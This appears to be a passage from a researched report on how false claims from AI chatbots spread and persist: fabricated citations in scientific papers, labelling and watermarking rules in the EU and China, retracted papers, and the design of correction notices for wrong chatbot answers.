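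Preprints.org did better in this respect, perhaps by accident. Its page for the second paper, *Withdrawn*, keeps the original title, so a search for the disease can also turn up the withdrawal. But the withdrawal came 23 months after the paper and three days after *Nature* reported that the disease was invented. Several AI systems also reportedly corrected their answers after that report.

### How a claim can lose its origin in someone's head

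These documents record what chatbots and authors wrote, but contain nothing about the people who asked a chatbot about sore eyes in 2024 or 2025, or what those people later told others. Two older findings suggest what may have happened.

Alison Fragale and Chip Heath reported in 2004 that people tend to assume that claims they find believable came from credible sources, the reverse of the familiar tendency to believe a claim more when it comes from a credible source. This fits the source monitoring framework, in which people who remember few details about a source fall back on plausibility.

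Suppose someone reads in a chatbot's answer that light from screens darkens the skin around the eyes. The claim sounds right, and a few months later they remember it but not the chatbot. When a friend asks where they heard it, they conclude that it must have been a doctor or a health magazine. The friend now has better grounds for believing the claim than the first person had, though nobody has lied. If the friend passes it on as something doctors say, the link to the chatbot is permanently lost.

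People would misremember some parts of the hoax as coming from a doctor more easily than others. The name is a poor candidate, because a doctor might notice that "mania" is a psychiatric term. The claim that screens are bad for the eyes is a much better one. The effect also depends on what people think of chatbots. Someone who considers ChatGPT a good source of medical information has no reason to remember a doctor instead, and might even credit ChatGPT with believable claims that came from elsewhere. Fragale and Heath did their research long before chatbots, so applying it to them is an inference.

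The second finding, by Lucía Vicente and Helena Matute in 2023, does involve AI. In three experiments, participants did a simulated medical diagnosis task, some with suggestions from an AI system that made systematic errors. The people who had its help made the same errors, and kept making them when they later did the task without it.

The AI's influence here did not depend on anyone remembering a claim. Someone who has picked up a wrong way of sorting samples may have no particular statement in mind to trace to a source, and a colleague who learns by watching them will pick up the same error with even less to go on. It is less clear that the participants had forgotten anything. They may have known they were following the AI's example and thought it a good one, as people do with a trusted teacher. Asking them why they had sorted a sample as they did would have helped to show whether they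 had forgotten the AI's role or were knowingly following its example.

Later experiments have tested memory instead of diagnosis, through conversation rather than simple suggestions. In the robbery interview, too, the chatbot's errors stayed in participants' memories after they had stopped using it.

### References to papers that do not exist

Bixonimania was a planted claim, and a single case can't show how often false claims from AI reach the scientific record. The best evidence on that question comes from fabricated references, which are citations of papers that don't exist. Language models produce them because they can compose a plausible title, authors and journal as easily as any other text. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) describes an early test by Walters and Wilder, who had two models write short literature reviews on 42 topics and checked all 636 references by hand. GPT-3.5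 had invented 55% of its references and GPT-4 18%. The problem persists in later models, as the title of *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) indicates.

The rate in published papers is far lower, as expected, since authors are supposed to check what a model gives them. Two large audits in 2026 tried to measure it. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University led the first, a letter to *The Lancet*, and Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) report the second in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*.

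| | Topaz's audit | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 2.5 million from PubMed Central, a biomedical archive | 2.5 million from PubMed Central and three preprint servers |
| References checked | 97.1 million | 111 million |
| What they counted | Single references that they could find in no database | The rise in untraceable references since before ChatGPT |
| Result | 4,046 between January 2023 and February 2026 | An estimated 146,932 in 2025 alone |

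In the first audit, one paper in 2,828 cited a nonexistent source in 2023, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). By 2025 it was one paper in 458, and for papers from early 2026 (up to about the third week of February) it was one in 277.

The totals are very far apart, and the different range of papers doesn't explain the gap. For PubMed Central alone, Zhao and colleagues estimate 8,140 fabricated references in August 2025, twice what Topaz's team found in over three years. Most of the gap probably comes from method. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), Topaz's team looked up each reference's identifier, a code that leads to a database record, and compared the record with what the citing paper claimed. They would probably have missed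 invented references that had no identifier. Zhao and colleagues could catch these because they searched for titles. But they couldn't tell which untraceable references were invented, only that there were more untraceable references than before ChatGPT. Anything else that made titles harder to trace after 2022 would inflate their estimate.

Topaz's figure is best read as a minimum. His system was right about 91% of the references it flagged, so a few hundred of the 4,046 may be real, but it probably missed many more fake ones. The estimate by Zhao and colleagues assumes that the trend up to August 2025 continued to December. In both audits, the sharpest rise came in the middle of 2024, about when papers written with ChatGPT's help would have started to appear in large numbers. Zhao and colleagues also found more untraceable references in papers whose wording showed signs of AI. AI may not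 be the only cause, because Topaz's team also found patterns typical of paper mills, businesses that sell fraudulent or shoddy manuscripts.

In Topaz's audit, 2,564 of the 2,810 affected papers had only one or two fabricated references. Most likely, an author took a list of references from a chatbot, checked some of them or none, and submitted the paper.

Invented references are harder to recognise as fake than Izgubljenovic was. Those that Topaz's team found fitted the paper's subject, followed the correct format and used the names of real researchers. When a fabricated reference in Zhao's data matched a real scientist, that scientist tended to be prominent, with about 69% more publications than the scientists in comparable genuine references. In Fragale and Heath's account, people gradually come to attribute a believable claim to a credible source, but a language model can supply such a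 source from the start.

Looking up a title takes seconds and could have exposed these references at several points, but mostly nobody did it. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of the nonexistent references submitted to arXiv, a large preprint server, got past its moderators, who do not routinely check reference lists. They also compared 2,241 biology preprints that had untraceable references with the versions that journals later published, and found that 85.3% of the fabricated references remained. The University of Eastern Finland reports in *International AI-assisted audit finds fabricated references* that publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected articles by the time of Topaz's audit.

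Searching for a reference may also be becoming a less reliable way to check that it exists. Google Scholar creates entries for works it has found only in other papers' reference lists, and Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of these entries with no real publication behind them, so an author who looks up an invented title may now find it there.

Checking that the reference existed, by hand or with software, would not have caught bixonimania. The reference in *Cureus* was to a real web page with the right title, and the page supported the sentence citing it. To spot the fake, someone had to read the paper or at least know how many Fitzpatrick skin types there are. The audits counted invented references, which Zhao and colleagues think are less common and easier to detect than real papers cited for things they do not say.

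### What nobody has followed

All of this concerns documents. An auditor can look up a reference in a dated article years later without relying on the author's memory. The reference in *Cureus* included the fake paper's web address. People don't usually memorize web addresses, so the authors, or whoever supplied the reference, almost certainly copied it from a screen.

Claims that pass from person to person leave no such trail, and the evidence about them comes from separate experiments that each measured one step. Readers of the nutrition text rarely mentioned AI when they passed it on to a friend, and people who worked with a chatbot later mistook some of its ideas for their own. Roughly 6% of readers who saw the note mentioned AI. If everyone who heard about the AI were just as unlikely to mention it, about four people in a thousand would hear about it after two steps. This estimate relies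 on one experiment with a chatty WhatsApp message, and people may be more careful with a claim about their health.

Nobody appears to have traced a chatbot's claim through several people, though it would not be hard. One person could get an answer from a chatbot and explain it a week later to a second person, who would explain it to a third. Researchers could then ask each of them where the claim came from, to see whether people leave out the chatbot because they have forgotten it, because they think it isn't worth mentioning, or because they now attribute the claim to a doctor.

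## Labelling rules and provenance records

People who repeat a chatbot's claim seldom mention the chatbot, so lawmakers and technology companies have tried to attach the origin to the content itself. The main attempts are Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, China's labelling measures, and Content Credentials, a technical standard for files. Such a mark helps against forgetting if people notice and remember it. Otherwise, it has to stay with the claim when someone restates it, or be available to look up later.

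### What European law requires

Article 50 of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. EU lawmakers postponed several other parts of the Act that summer, in a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus, but this start date stayed the same, according to the law firm Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The only delay within the article was for hidden marks that software can read. Companies whose AI systems were on the market before 2 August had until 2 December to add them, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026) reports that this extension ended on schedule. Companies that break the rules risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

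Chatbot makers have to tell people they are talking to an AI system, unless this is obvious. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), one prominent notice before the first conversation is usually enough. The Commission expects reminders in riskier settings such as health or financial advice, but also wants to avoid "banner blindness", in which people stop seeing a notice because it appears so often. Nearly all of Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants knew without a label that they were talking to a chatbot, so most users will learn little from the notice. The notice also doesn't mark which facts came from the conversation.

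Organisations and professionals who publish AI-made content must visibly label deepfakes and text that informs the public on matters of public interest. But text needs no label if a person has reviewed its substance and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* gives academic peer review as an example. The *Cureus* article that cited the invented eye disease had passed peer review, so an AI-written article that made the same mistake today would probably need no label. Private individuals are also exempt, including most people who pass a chatbot's claim on to friends.

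The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) explains how to label such content. Signing it is voluntary, but the Commission accepts it as a way of complying with the law. About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July. Signatories agree to put the letters "AI" near the headline or at the top of a text, where readers can see them without clicking. That should work better than the note below the nutrition text, which most readers missed. The Commission also tested icons in several countries and found that people noticed and understood them better when they included a word such as "modified". The tests covered what people noticed, understood and trusted, but apparently not what they remembered later.

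### A watermark in the wording

A picture or a PDF can carry its hidden mark as metadata, which is information stored in the file alongside the content, but a chatbot's answer pasted into an email can't. Companies that signed the code therefore put a watermark in the wording of any plain text longer than 200 tokens. Tokens are the words and word fragments in which language models write, and 200 of them make roughly 150 words, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*.

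The watermark slightly influences which words the model chooses. In a simple version of the method, a secret rule sorts the possible next tokens into two halves, and the model leans towards one of them. Software that knows the rule then counts the favoured tokens. Suppose that they make up 65% of a watermarked text and 50% of any other text (both figures are invented):

| Watermarked text | Favoured tokens | Chance that an unmarked text of this length has as many |
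|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens, unchanged | 130 | less than 1 in 50,000 |
| 200 tokens, half of them replaced | 115 | about 1 in 50 |
| 20 tokens, unchanged | 13 | about 1 in 8 |

The claim that bananas ripen faster next to apples fits into 20 tokens, so even an exact copy would reveal little about whether it came from an AI system. If someone completely rewords the claim, there is nothing left to detect.

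Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, describes the same limits in *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. Its watermark stays in place when people copy and paste the text and may survive some editing, but paraphrase or translation can remove it. Other companies that have signed this part of the code include Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, according to the European Commission. Search Engine Journal reports that OpenAI had dropped its own plans for a text watermark in 2024, after a survey in which almost 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use ChatGPT less if it watermarked its text.

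Readers can't see the watermark, and most can't test for it. Because results for plain text can mislead, the code lets companies restrict their detectors to approved users such as journalists, researchers and regulators, as Anthropic has done for now. A match shows only that Claude processed the text. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warns that a press release written by a person could carry the mark because Claude tidied it up. According to Uuk, the watermark contains nothing that identifies a person or a conversation. This protects users' privacy, but it also prevents anyone from tracing the mark back to the original answer.

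### China's visible labels

China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content have applied since 1 September 2025 and require more visible labelling of text. Chatbots and writing tools must put a notice at the start, middle or end of the text, or in the interface around it. Files that users download or export must also contain a visible label, and their metadata must name the provider and give a reference number for the content.

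Users can ask for a version without the visible label if they accept responsibility for labelling it. The provider must then keep records of the recipients for at least six months. The measures have no general exemption for text that an editor has reviewed.

Social media platforms must check the metadata of what people post. They label a post as AI-generated if the metadata identify it that way, as possibly AI-generated if only the user declares it, and as suspected AI-generated if the platform just finds signs of AI. These three labels show uncertainty more accurately than a single label would, but readers have to notice and remember a finer distinction. Lin and Zhang's red notice on Chinese health posts, which also referred to detection, made false posts more credible.

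The measures forbid people to maliciously remove or hide labels. Someone who reads a labelled answer and explains it to a colleague has not removed the label, but the colleague does not hear it. The reference number could help an investigator trace an intact file to its provider, but it is lost when someone copies only a sentence from the file.

### Content Credentials

Content Credentials are provenance records stored in files. They come from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, and can state what tool made a file and how people edited it. A digital signature lets software detect whether anyone has since altered the file or the record, but it doesn't guarantee that the content is true. Content Credentials are voluntary, although companies can use them to meet the EU code's requirement for signed metadata.

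On websites that support the standard, readers can click a small icon to see the file's history. Anthropic attaches credentials to images that Claude generates and offers a free tool that anyone can use to check for them. The credential stays with an intact copy of the file, but taking a screenshot removes it, and re-saving the file in another format can too. The standard also allows for a watermark that links to a stored copy of the record, which helps if the metadata is lost. An answer in a chat window has no credential because it is not a file.

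The kinds of mark compare as follows, with saved records of AI use included:

| | Noticed? | Remembered? | Travels with a restated claim? | Can someone look it up later? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that one is talking to a chatbot | By almost everyone | For the conversation, on the same day | No | No |
| Visible AI label (EU or China) | Often missed online | Untested after a delay | No | Only by finding the labelled original |
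| Watermark in text | Invisible | Nothing to remember | No | By approved users who have the original wording |
| Content Credential | Where a website shows it | Untested after a delay | No | By anyone with an intact file |
| Chat history or writing log | The user need not notice it | The user need not remember it | No | By its owner, if they think to look |

Labels and provenance records are attached to a particular text, file or conversation, so they don't carry over when someone restates a claim. The person restating it has to supply the source. A visible label can help only if they remember it, but they can still check a stored record after they have forgotten, if they think to do so.

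### Labels on false images

Even while people can see a label, it may do little to stop them from believing a false claim. Weikmann, Tulin and colleagues (2025), in *No easy fix to countering AI-generated visual disinformation*, showed each of 1,018 Dutch adults one invented social media post with an AI-generated picture. Some posts exaggerated the effects of climate change, for example by showing the Frisian Islands under water. Others were hostile to immigration, such as one showing refugees camping in a public park.

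A quarter of the posts had no label. The others had an AI label, a fact-checkers' label or a community note, which is a comment that other users add to a post. All three carried the same message, that the picture came from AI and the claim was misleading. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how credible the picture was and how far they agreed that the event had happened.

| | Credibility of the picture | Agreement with the false claim |
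|---|---|---|
| No label | 3.72 | 3.07 |
| AI label | 3.50 | 2.84 |
| Fact-checkers' label | 3.46 | 2.76 |
| Community note | 3.33 | 2.69 |

The four groups did not differ reliably on either question, and Weikmann and colleagues conclude that labels have limited impact overall. That may be slightly too pessimistic. All three labelled groups gave lower ratings than the unlabelled one, and together they averaged about 0.3 points less on both questions. A rough calculation, assuming groups of equal size, puts this gap at more than twice its standard error. Labels in general therefore probably had a small effect, but the experiment was too small to confirm it for each label separately.

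The AI label in this experiment also did more than Article 50 requires, because it marked the claim as misleading. The EU code's label is meant to disclose only the content's artificial origin, not whether people can trust it. A label that mentions only the origin would probably do less to counter a false claim than the one Weikmann and colleagues tested.

Community notes did better on immigration, where they lowered agreement with the false claim from 3.31 to 2.56. They reduced the picture's credibility most among people with strong anti-immigration views, who might have been expected to resist a correction. They had no such effect for climate change. The immigration result comes from half of the sample and is one of many comparisons, so it needs to be replicated.

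At the end of the survey, which typically took about seven minutes, participants reported which label they thought they had seen. Their answers were less accurate for community notes than for either of the other labels. So the label that seemed to work best on immigration was the one whose source people remembered least well. This makes sense if the sentence about the misleading claim caused most of the effect, because people can use such a correction without remembering who issued it.

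### What a missing label seems to mean

Labels on some content also change how people judge unlabelled content. False items without a warning become more believable when other items carry one, which psychologists call the implied truth effect. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues, 2026) reports that this happens even when researchers explain the labelling policy to participants. The finding concerns warnings about disputed content, so applying it to AI labels is an inference.

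Some extra trust in unlabelled content is reasonable. Suppose that AI wrote 30 of every 100 articles on a website, and that the site labels 18 of those 30. The chance that an unlabelled article came from AI is then 12 in 82, or about 15%, half of what it would be if the site labelled nothing. A reader who believes the law requires a label on all AI text might wrongly put that chance at zero. In Europe, an unlabelled article may come from a human author, but it may also be AI text that an editor reviewed, that a private person posted, or that a publisher left unlabelled in breach of the rules.

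Months after reading a labelled AI article, someone who expects AI text to be labelled may not remember the label and so assume that a person wrote the article. People can also remember a label that wasn't there, as some users of Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's unlabelled chatbot did. No one appears to have tested for either error after a delay.

Wrong labels are also a problem, because people often have nothing to check them against. Mitrevska and colleagues recorded the brain activity and eye movements of 30 people as they looked at real and AI-generated faces, some with a correct or incorrect label. The brain responses they analysed did not clearly differ between real and generated faces, but did vary with the label. A person whose writing or photograph is mistakenly labelled as AI-generated may therefore struggle to convince others that it is their own work.

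### Recording AI use as it happens

A publisher can label AI text correctly only if it knows which text came from AI, and that often depends on what a writer remembers. In the experiment with the 40 ideas, people often claimed a chatbot's ideas as their own, and the researchers see relying on memory as a practical problem for the new rules. In the University of Bayreuth's *Bayreuth Study Reveals Memory Gaps Regarding AI-Generated Content* (2026), Tim Zindulka calls it unrealistic to expect students to declare from memory how they used AI in their coursework. He recommends documenting the process from the start.

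Many people already have a provenance record in their chat history. Someone who wonders where they learned about bananas and apples can search it for "banana" and find the chatbot's answer in its original wording, including any doubts it expressed that they have since forgotten. The history also shows whether they or the chatbot raised an idea first.

Writing software can keep a similar record next to the text. HaLLMark, a research tool from 2024, stores a writer's exchanges with a language model and displays them visually so that the writer can see what the model contributed. Its developers tried it with 13 creative writers and found that it helped the writers keep a sense of control and ownership of their text. That is encouraging, but such a small trial could hardly show whether a record makes later declarations more accurate.

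If a writer puts a chatbot's idea into their own words, which is the case people remember worst, a log that marks only pasted text will record the sentence as typed by hand. The log also has to include the conversation, and someone still has to read it and decide whether the idea in the text is the one the chatbot suggested.

Even a complete log covers only one tool. A student can ask a chatbot on a phone and type the answer into the essay, and the log will show only typing. If a university treats a log with no AI use as proof that a student worked alone, it makes the same mistake as a reader who trusts every unlabelled article. This also penalises students who use the recommended tool openly.

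Software can record AI use automatically with little effort, but the records can seriously compromise privacy. Chat histories contain health worries, half-finished thoughts and other people's personal details, so a university that asks for a complete history learns far more than how a student used AI. Students could instead keep their own records and hand over only the relevant parts, although they could then leave out anything inconvenient.

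The EU code lets AI companies decide whether to log what their systems write, although the first draft required logging "where necessary", according to the law firm Freshfields. Companies that do keep logs may record only the output. They must give users control over what is stored and delete the logs once they have served their purpose. These rules protect people from companies keeping a record of everything they ask. But people may hold a belief for years, so a log meant to show them where it came from has to still exist after they have forgotten.

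A user can keep a much smaller record for the few claims that matter. Someone who copies a medicine dose into their notes can add "from ChatGPT, not checked" on the same line. This label takes a few seconds to write and stays with the note, including in a photo sent to a relative. It reveals nothing else about the conversation.

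## Retracted papers and the design of correction notices

A label or a chat log can show where a claim came from, but if the claim turns out to be false, someone still has to tell the people who already believe it. Scientific journals have done this for decades by publishing retractions, which are public notices withdrawing papers found to be fraudulent or badly wrong. Databases such as PubMed and Retraction Watch record these notices. Researchers who relied on a retracted paper can usually be found because they left a dated reference and an email address, but people who repeat a chatbot's claim to a friend leave no such record.

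### Citing a paper after its retraction

Hsiao and Schneider (2022), in *Continued use of retracted papers*, collected the sentences in which other articles cited 7,813 retracted papers listed in PubMed, the main index of biomedical research. Of the 13,252 such sentences in articles published after the calendar year of the retraction, only 722 (5.4%) acknowledged the retraction. Authors also cited the papers in much the same parts of their articles as before the retraction.

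This count misses authors who mentioned the retraction elsewhere, such as in the reference list. But most of the smaller counts that Hsiao and Schneider review, which go back to the 1990s, were also below 7%. Researchers still quote the 5.4% figure, as in *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?* (2026).

Authors are much more likely to mention a retraction when it has been in the news. According to *Assessment of Citations of the Retracted Article by Wakefield et al*, 71.7% of the works that cited Andrew Wakefield's fraudulent paper on vaccines and autism between 2011 and 2018 documented its retraction. For two retracted papers about Covid-19, the share was nearly half.

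Cabanac and Weber-Boer, in *Postretraction References in Biomedical and Clinical Sciences*, searched the reference lists of 12.2 million articles for papers that journals had already retracted. They found 688 such references in 2005 and 15,339 in 2024. The share of articles with at least one rose from one in 546 to one in 71 over the same period. Part of the rise probably comes from journals retracting more papers, which leaves more of them to cite.

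The typical retracted paper receives few citations a year or more after its retraction. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, checked a random sample of 397 retracted papers and found that 53% had at least one such citation. The median was one, and the most for any paper was 637.

Retraction seems to reduce citations to well-known papers. *Are Widely Known Findings Easier to Retract?* (2025) compares retracted papers with similar unretracted ones. Papers that researchers had cited more often before retraction lost more citations after it. Retractions of well-known papers also get more attention, so more people hear about them.

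Marking a rarely cited paper more clearly as retracted may not help much. In *Characteristics of retracted articles in ophthalmology*, retracted papers with the word "retraction" in their titles received a median of one later citation, the same as those without it. But with so few citations, the comparison could hardly have shown a benefit.

Notices also tend to come late. Retraction Watch's *Black marks on published papers don't change citation rates, new study finds* describes 172 papers by one researcher, whose integrity critics had questioned in 2019. When editors published notices, they did so an average of five years after the paper. Citations to the papers peaked roughly four to five years after publication, so many researchers had already cited them by the time a notice appeared.

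### Writing to the people who relied on it

A public notice helps only people who come across it. In *Notifying Authors That They Have Cited a Retracted Article*, DeVito, Cunningham and Goldacre tested whether emailing people directly works better. They randomly divided 15,921 retracted articles into two groups and, early in 2024, emailed authors who had cited articles in one group. Of these emails, 246,749 were deliverable. Of the 15,667 people who answered a survey question, 80.6% had not known about any of the retractions. But over the following year, researchers cited the articles in the two groups about equally often.

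The emails may still have changed some people's minds. The trial counted new citations by anybody, but the emails went only to people who had already cited the article. Those people may have had no plans to cite it again, and anyone citing it for the first time had received no email. The survey answers may also be unrepresentative, since there was only about one for every 16 emails.

In *Effect of Alerting Authors of Systematic Reviews and Guidelines*, Avenell, Bolland and colleagues looked for treatment guidelines and systematic reviews, which pool the results of earlier trials, that relied on any of 27 retracted trials. They found 88 and judged that 45 would probably reach different findings without the retracted trials, 39 of them substantially different. They then contacted authors about 86 of the publications, in some cases copying in the journal's editor. About half replied, but a year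 later only nine publications had been corrected. Correcting a review takes much more work than replying to an email, because it means redoing the analysis and getting a journal to publish it.

Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, recalculated 3,902 pooled analyses after removing the retracted trials. In 8.4% of them, the treatment's apparent effect changed direction, and in 16.0% the result gained or lost statistical significance. The researchers also found 157 guideline documents that used evidence from 68 reviews whose conclusions the retracted trials had distorted.

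A doctor who follows such a guideline may never have heard of the trial. The retraction notice names the trial but not the recommendation based on it, so even a doctor who reads the notice may not realise that it affects their practice. This is one reason to expect a conclusion to be harder to reverse than the claim behind it. The warehouse fire experiment also supports this, since students who remembered the correction still blamed the paint and gas. But few studies directly compare how far a correction shifts belief in a claim with how far it shifts the conclusions drawn from it, so I consider this likely but not established.

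### ChatGPT and discredited papers

People who learn about research from a chatbot don't see the notice on the journal's website, so they depend on the chatbot to mention it. Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues (2025), in *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, tested this in September 2024 with GPT-4o mini, a small model that ChatGPT used at the time. They chose 217 papers that had attracted a lot of attention online and that journals had retracted or critics had seriously questioned. They submitted each paper's title and abstract 30 times and asked the model to rate the paper's quality on the one-to-four-star scale that British universities use.

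None of the model's 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or correction, or any of the errors behind one. The model gave about 73% of the papers an average rating between three stars ("internationally excellent") and four ("world leading"). Its training cutoff can't explain this, because only eight of the papers received their first serious criticism after that date.

The researchers had not asked whether the papers were still valid, and about three in ten were not straightforward retractions. For some, the journal had only published a correction or an expression of concern. The researchers therefore also took 61 claims from retracted papers and asked ChatGPT ten times whether each was true. It rated the claim true, partly true or consistent with research in about two thirds of its answers, and false in only 7 of 610. Claims from retracted papers can still be true, but at least one of these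 was false. ChatGPT supported the claim that *Acinonyx kurteni* is the earliest known cheetah, although the only fossil is a forgery and the journal retracted the paper in 2012. Its answers were more cautious about well-known health controversies such as ivermectin and Covid-19.

Horizons' *AI doesn't recognise when an article has been retracted* quotes the computer scientist Debora Weber-Wulff, who points out that people also struggle to find out whether a paper has been retracted, because journals and universities are reluctant to mark retractions properly.

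Newer chatbots have done better, though not well. Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, asked nine free AI tools five questions about each of 15 retracted papers in the summer of 2025, including whether the paper had been retracted and why. ChatGPT 5 did best, answering all five questions correctly for eight papers. Three tools designed for researchers did not answer all five correctly for any paper. These models are also out of date, so current ones may do better.

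A retraction or correction notice seems to work on a language model if it comes with the text. Thelwall and colleagues accidentally submitted two papers whose abstracts had been replaced by retraction notices, and ChatGPT gave them average ratings of 1.01 and 1.13 stars. Gracia tested models on mistakes in European laws that the EU had officially corrected. Shown the original and corrected wording side by side, five models chose the corrected wording 53% of the time, about the same as guessing. When each version came with its date and a label that identified the correction, the four larger models chose correctly 99% to 100% of the time.

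Retraction notices are often missing from the text that developers use to train models. Gracia estimates that one large collection of scientific papers for training contains about 12,200 retracted papers, with no mention of the retraction for 79% of them. This estimate is approximate because an AI model did nearly all the checking. Developers could add the missing notices from public databases.

### What makes a correction last

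When a correction does reach people, its timing affects how much they remember. In *Timing matters when correcting fake news*, Brashier, Pennycook and colleagues (2021) showed 18 true and 18 false headlines to 2,683 people. Some people saw a "true" or "false" tag just before each headline, some saw it alongside the headline, and others saw it just after rating the headline's accuracy. A control group saw no tags. A week later, everyone rated the headlines again without tags.

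| When the tag appeared | Headlines misjudged a week later, compared with no tag |
|---|---|
| After the headline | 25.3% fewer |
| Alongside it | 8.6% fewer |
| Before it | 6.6% more in one experiment, 5.7% fewer in the other |

Much of the advantage of tagging headlines afterwards came from greater belief in the true ones. For false headlines, tags afterwards reduced belief about one and a half times as much as tags alongside, but this difference was not reliable. Both reduced belief more than tags beforehand. Brashier and colleagues think that a tag after a judgement acts as feedback, which people remember well, particularly if it surprises them. People who see "false" first may skip the headline and never connect it with the tag.

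The tags came seconds after the headlines, so the experiment can't show how well a correction works months later. The researchers suggest that a longer gap might even help, since delayed feedback can improve learning.

A one-word tag gives the reader nothing to replace the false claim. A good correction supplies another explanation, as with the warehouse fire, and answers the specific points that people found convincing. The debunking of ChatGPT's article on trickle-down economics did not answer those points one by one, which may be partly why it had less than half the usual effect of a correction.

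Repeating a false claim while clearly labelling it as false generally helps people remember that it was corrected. Writers of corrections used to worry that repetition would make the claim more familiar and so more believable, but *Sustaining corrected beliefs in false news headlines over time* (Wahlheim, Kemp and colleagues, 2025) reviews the evidence and reports that careful studies have not found belief rising above its original level. In the second experiment in *Fake news reminders and veracity labels differentially benefit memory and belief accuracy*, participants sometimes recalled a false headline when trying to recall the true one. They believed it least if the correction had repeated the headline and labelled it as false.

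The effect of even a good correction fades. *Longitudinal dynamics of fact-checking and misinformation correction* (2026), a summary of two experiments by Chae, Groeling and Song with nearly 7,000 people, reports that most of a fact-check's effect on beliefs disappeared within two weeks. Reminders to think about accuracy made the effect last longer, but the summary gives no figures for how much longer.

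The three researchers think that people mostly do not forget the correction, but that it stops coming to mind. Wahlheim and colleagues describe a study in which forgetting played a larger role. A month after a correction, the more people had forgotten that false statements had been corrected, the more their belief in those statements had moved back towards its original level. Someone who still has the correction in memory may need only a brief prompt when the subject comes up, while someone who has forgotten it needs the whole explanation again.

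### A wrong answer about ibuprofen

This could apply to chatbots. In a hypothetical case, a chatbot tells thousands of users that ibuprofen is safe to take with warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, though the combination can cause serious bleeding. The company discovers the error a month later. Of the users it told, 1,000 take warfarin and sometimes need a painkiller.

The company could rely on its standing disclaimer that the chatbot can make mistakes. It could fix the model, so that anyone who asks again gets the right answer. Or it could search its chat logs and send each affected user a notice like this:

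"On 3 March you asked our chatbot whether you could take ibuprofen with warfarin. It wrongly told you that this was safe. The chatbot confused ibuprofen with paracetamol, which doctors usually prefer for people on warfarin. Taking ibuprofen with warfarin can cause serious bleeding. If you have taken both, please contact your doctor or pharmacist today. If you passed this answer on to anyone, please tell them it was wrong."

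Assume that 5% of the users at risk ask the same question again within a month, that the company's search finds 90% of the conversations, and that 60% of users open the notice. These figures are invented too.

| | Users reached, out of 1,000 | What they have to remember | Explains the error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing disclaimer | All, but it does not mention ibuprofen | That the claim came from the chatbot | No |
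| Correct answer to the next question | 50 | The earlier answer, to notice that it has changed | Only if the chatbot brings up the earlier answer |
| Direct notice | 540 | Nothing | Yes |

The chatbot's disclaimer was already on the screen when users read the wrong answer. It also helps only those who remember that the information came from a chatbot, just as a report that a tabloid made up its health pages helps only readers who remember which claims they read there.

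Fixing the model protects new users, so it is worth doing whatever else the company does. But people who think they know the answer have little reason to ask again. Those who do may not recognise the new answer as a correction, because chatbots can answer the same question differently by chance. Thelwall and colleagues repeatedly asked ChatGPT about 61 claims from retracted papers. For five of the claims, they got at least one answer that the claim was true and at least one that it was unproven or untrue.

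The notice identifies both the claim and the conversation, so users can act on it without item memory or source memory. It also replaces the false explanation with another, the confusion with paracetamol. Fading matters less here than it does for political beliefs, because a user who phones a pharmacist the same day has acted on the notice before its effect can fade. The company could send a reminder two weeks later, or have the chatbot mention the mistake when the user next asks about painkillers.

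A chatbot company is in some ways better placed than a journal to notify people of a correction. A journal knows who cited a paper but not who read it, whereas the company may have the user's address and the exact words they read. The user can also correct the mistake without publishing anything, while correcting a medical guideline requires publishing a revision.

Correction notices also have drawbacks. The company cannot reach people who used the chatbot without an account or whose conversations it has deleted. Searching everyone's chats for questions about medicines is intrusive, and a message that mentions warfarin could reveal an illness to someone who shares the phone. The company could email only "Important correction to an earlier answer" and put the details behind a login, but then fewer people would read them. If it sent a notice for every small mistake, users would start ignoring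 the notices, so it would have to send them only for errors that could hurt someone.

Companies may also hesitate to issue correction notices for legal reasons. Thelwall and colleagues note that AI companies could be liable if wrong answers injure people, although it may be difficult to prove that an answer caused the injury. A notice would be written proof that the company knew of the error, but it could also prevent the injury.

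In June 2025, Thelwall and colleagues asked OpenAI's support chatbot how ChatGPT deals with retractions. The chatbot replied that ChatGPT "won't independently alert you or filter out retracted research", and the company's help pages did not mention the subject. A support chatbot's answer is weak evidence of company policy, and this one concerned only new answers. To send notices about past answers, the company would also have to identify the people who had read each error.

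### A chatbot as the corrector

A chatbot can also correct false beliefs, whatever their source. Unlike a printed notice, it can respond to the reasons a particular person gives. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) describes research by Costello and colleagues, who found that conversations with a chatbot reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 22% and that the reduction lasted. When the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people without giving counterevidence, the effect disappeared. This suggests that the facts changed people's minds, as they do in a detailed written correction.

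Rani and colleagues tested whether people also learn to spot falsehoods on their own. In three sessions over a month, 67 people judged whether news headlines with pictures were real or fake, discussed them with a chatbot based on GPT-4o, and judged them again. They then judged new items alone.

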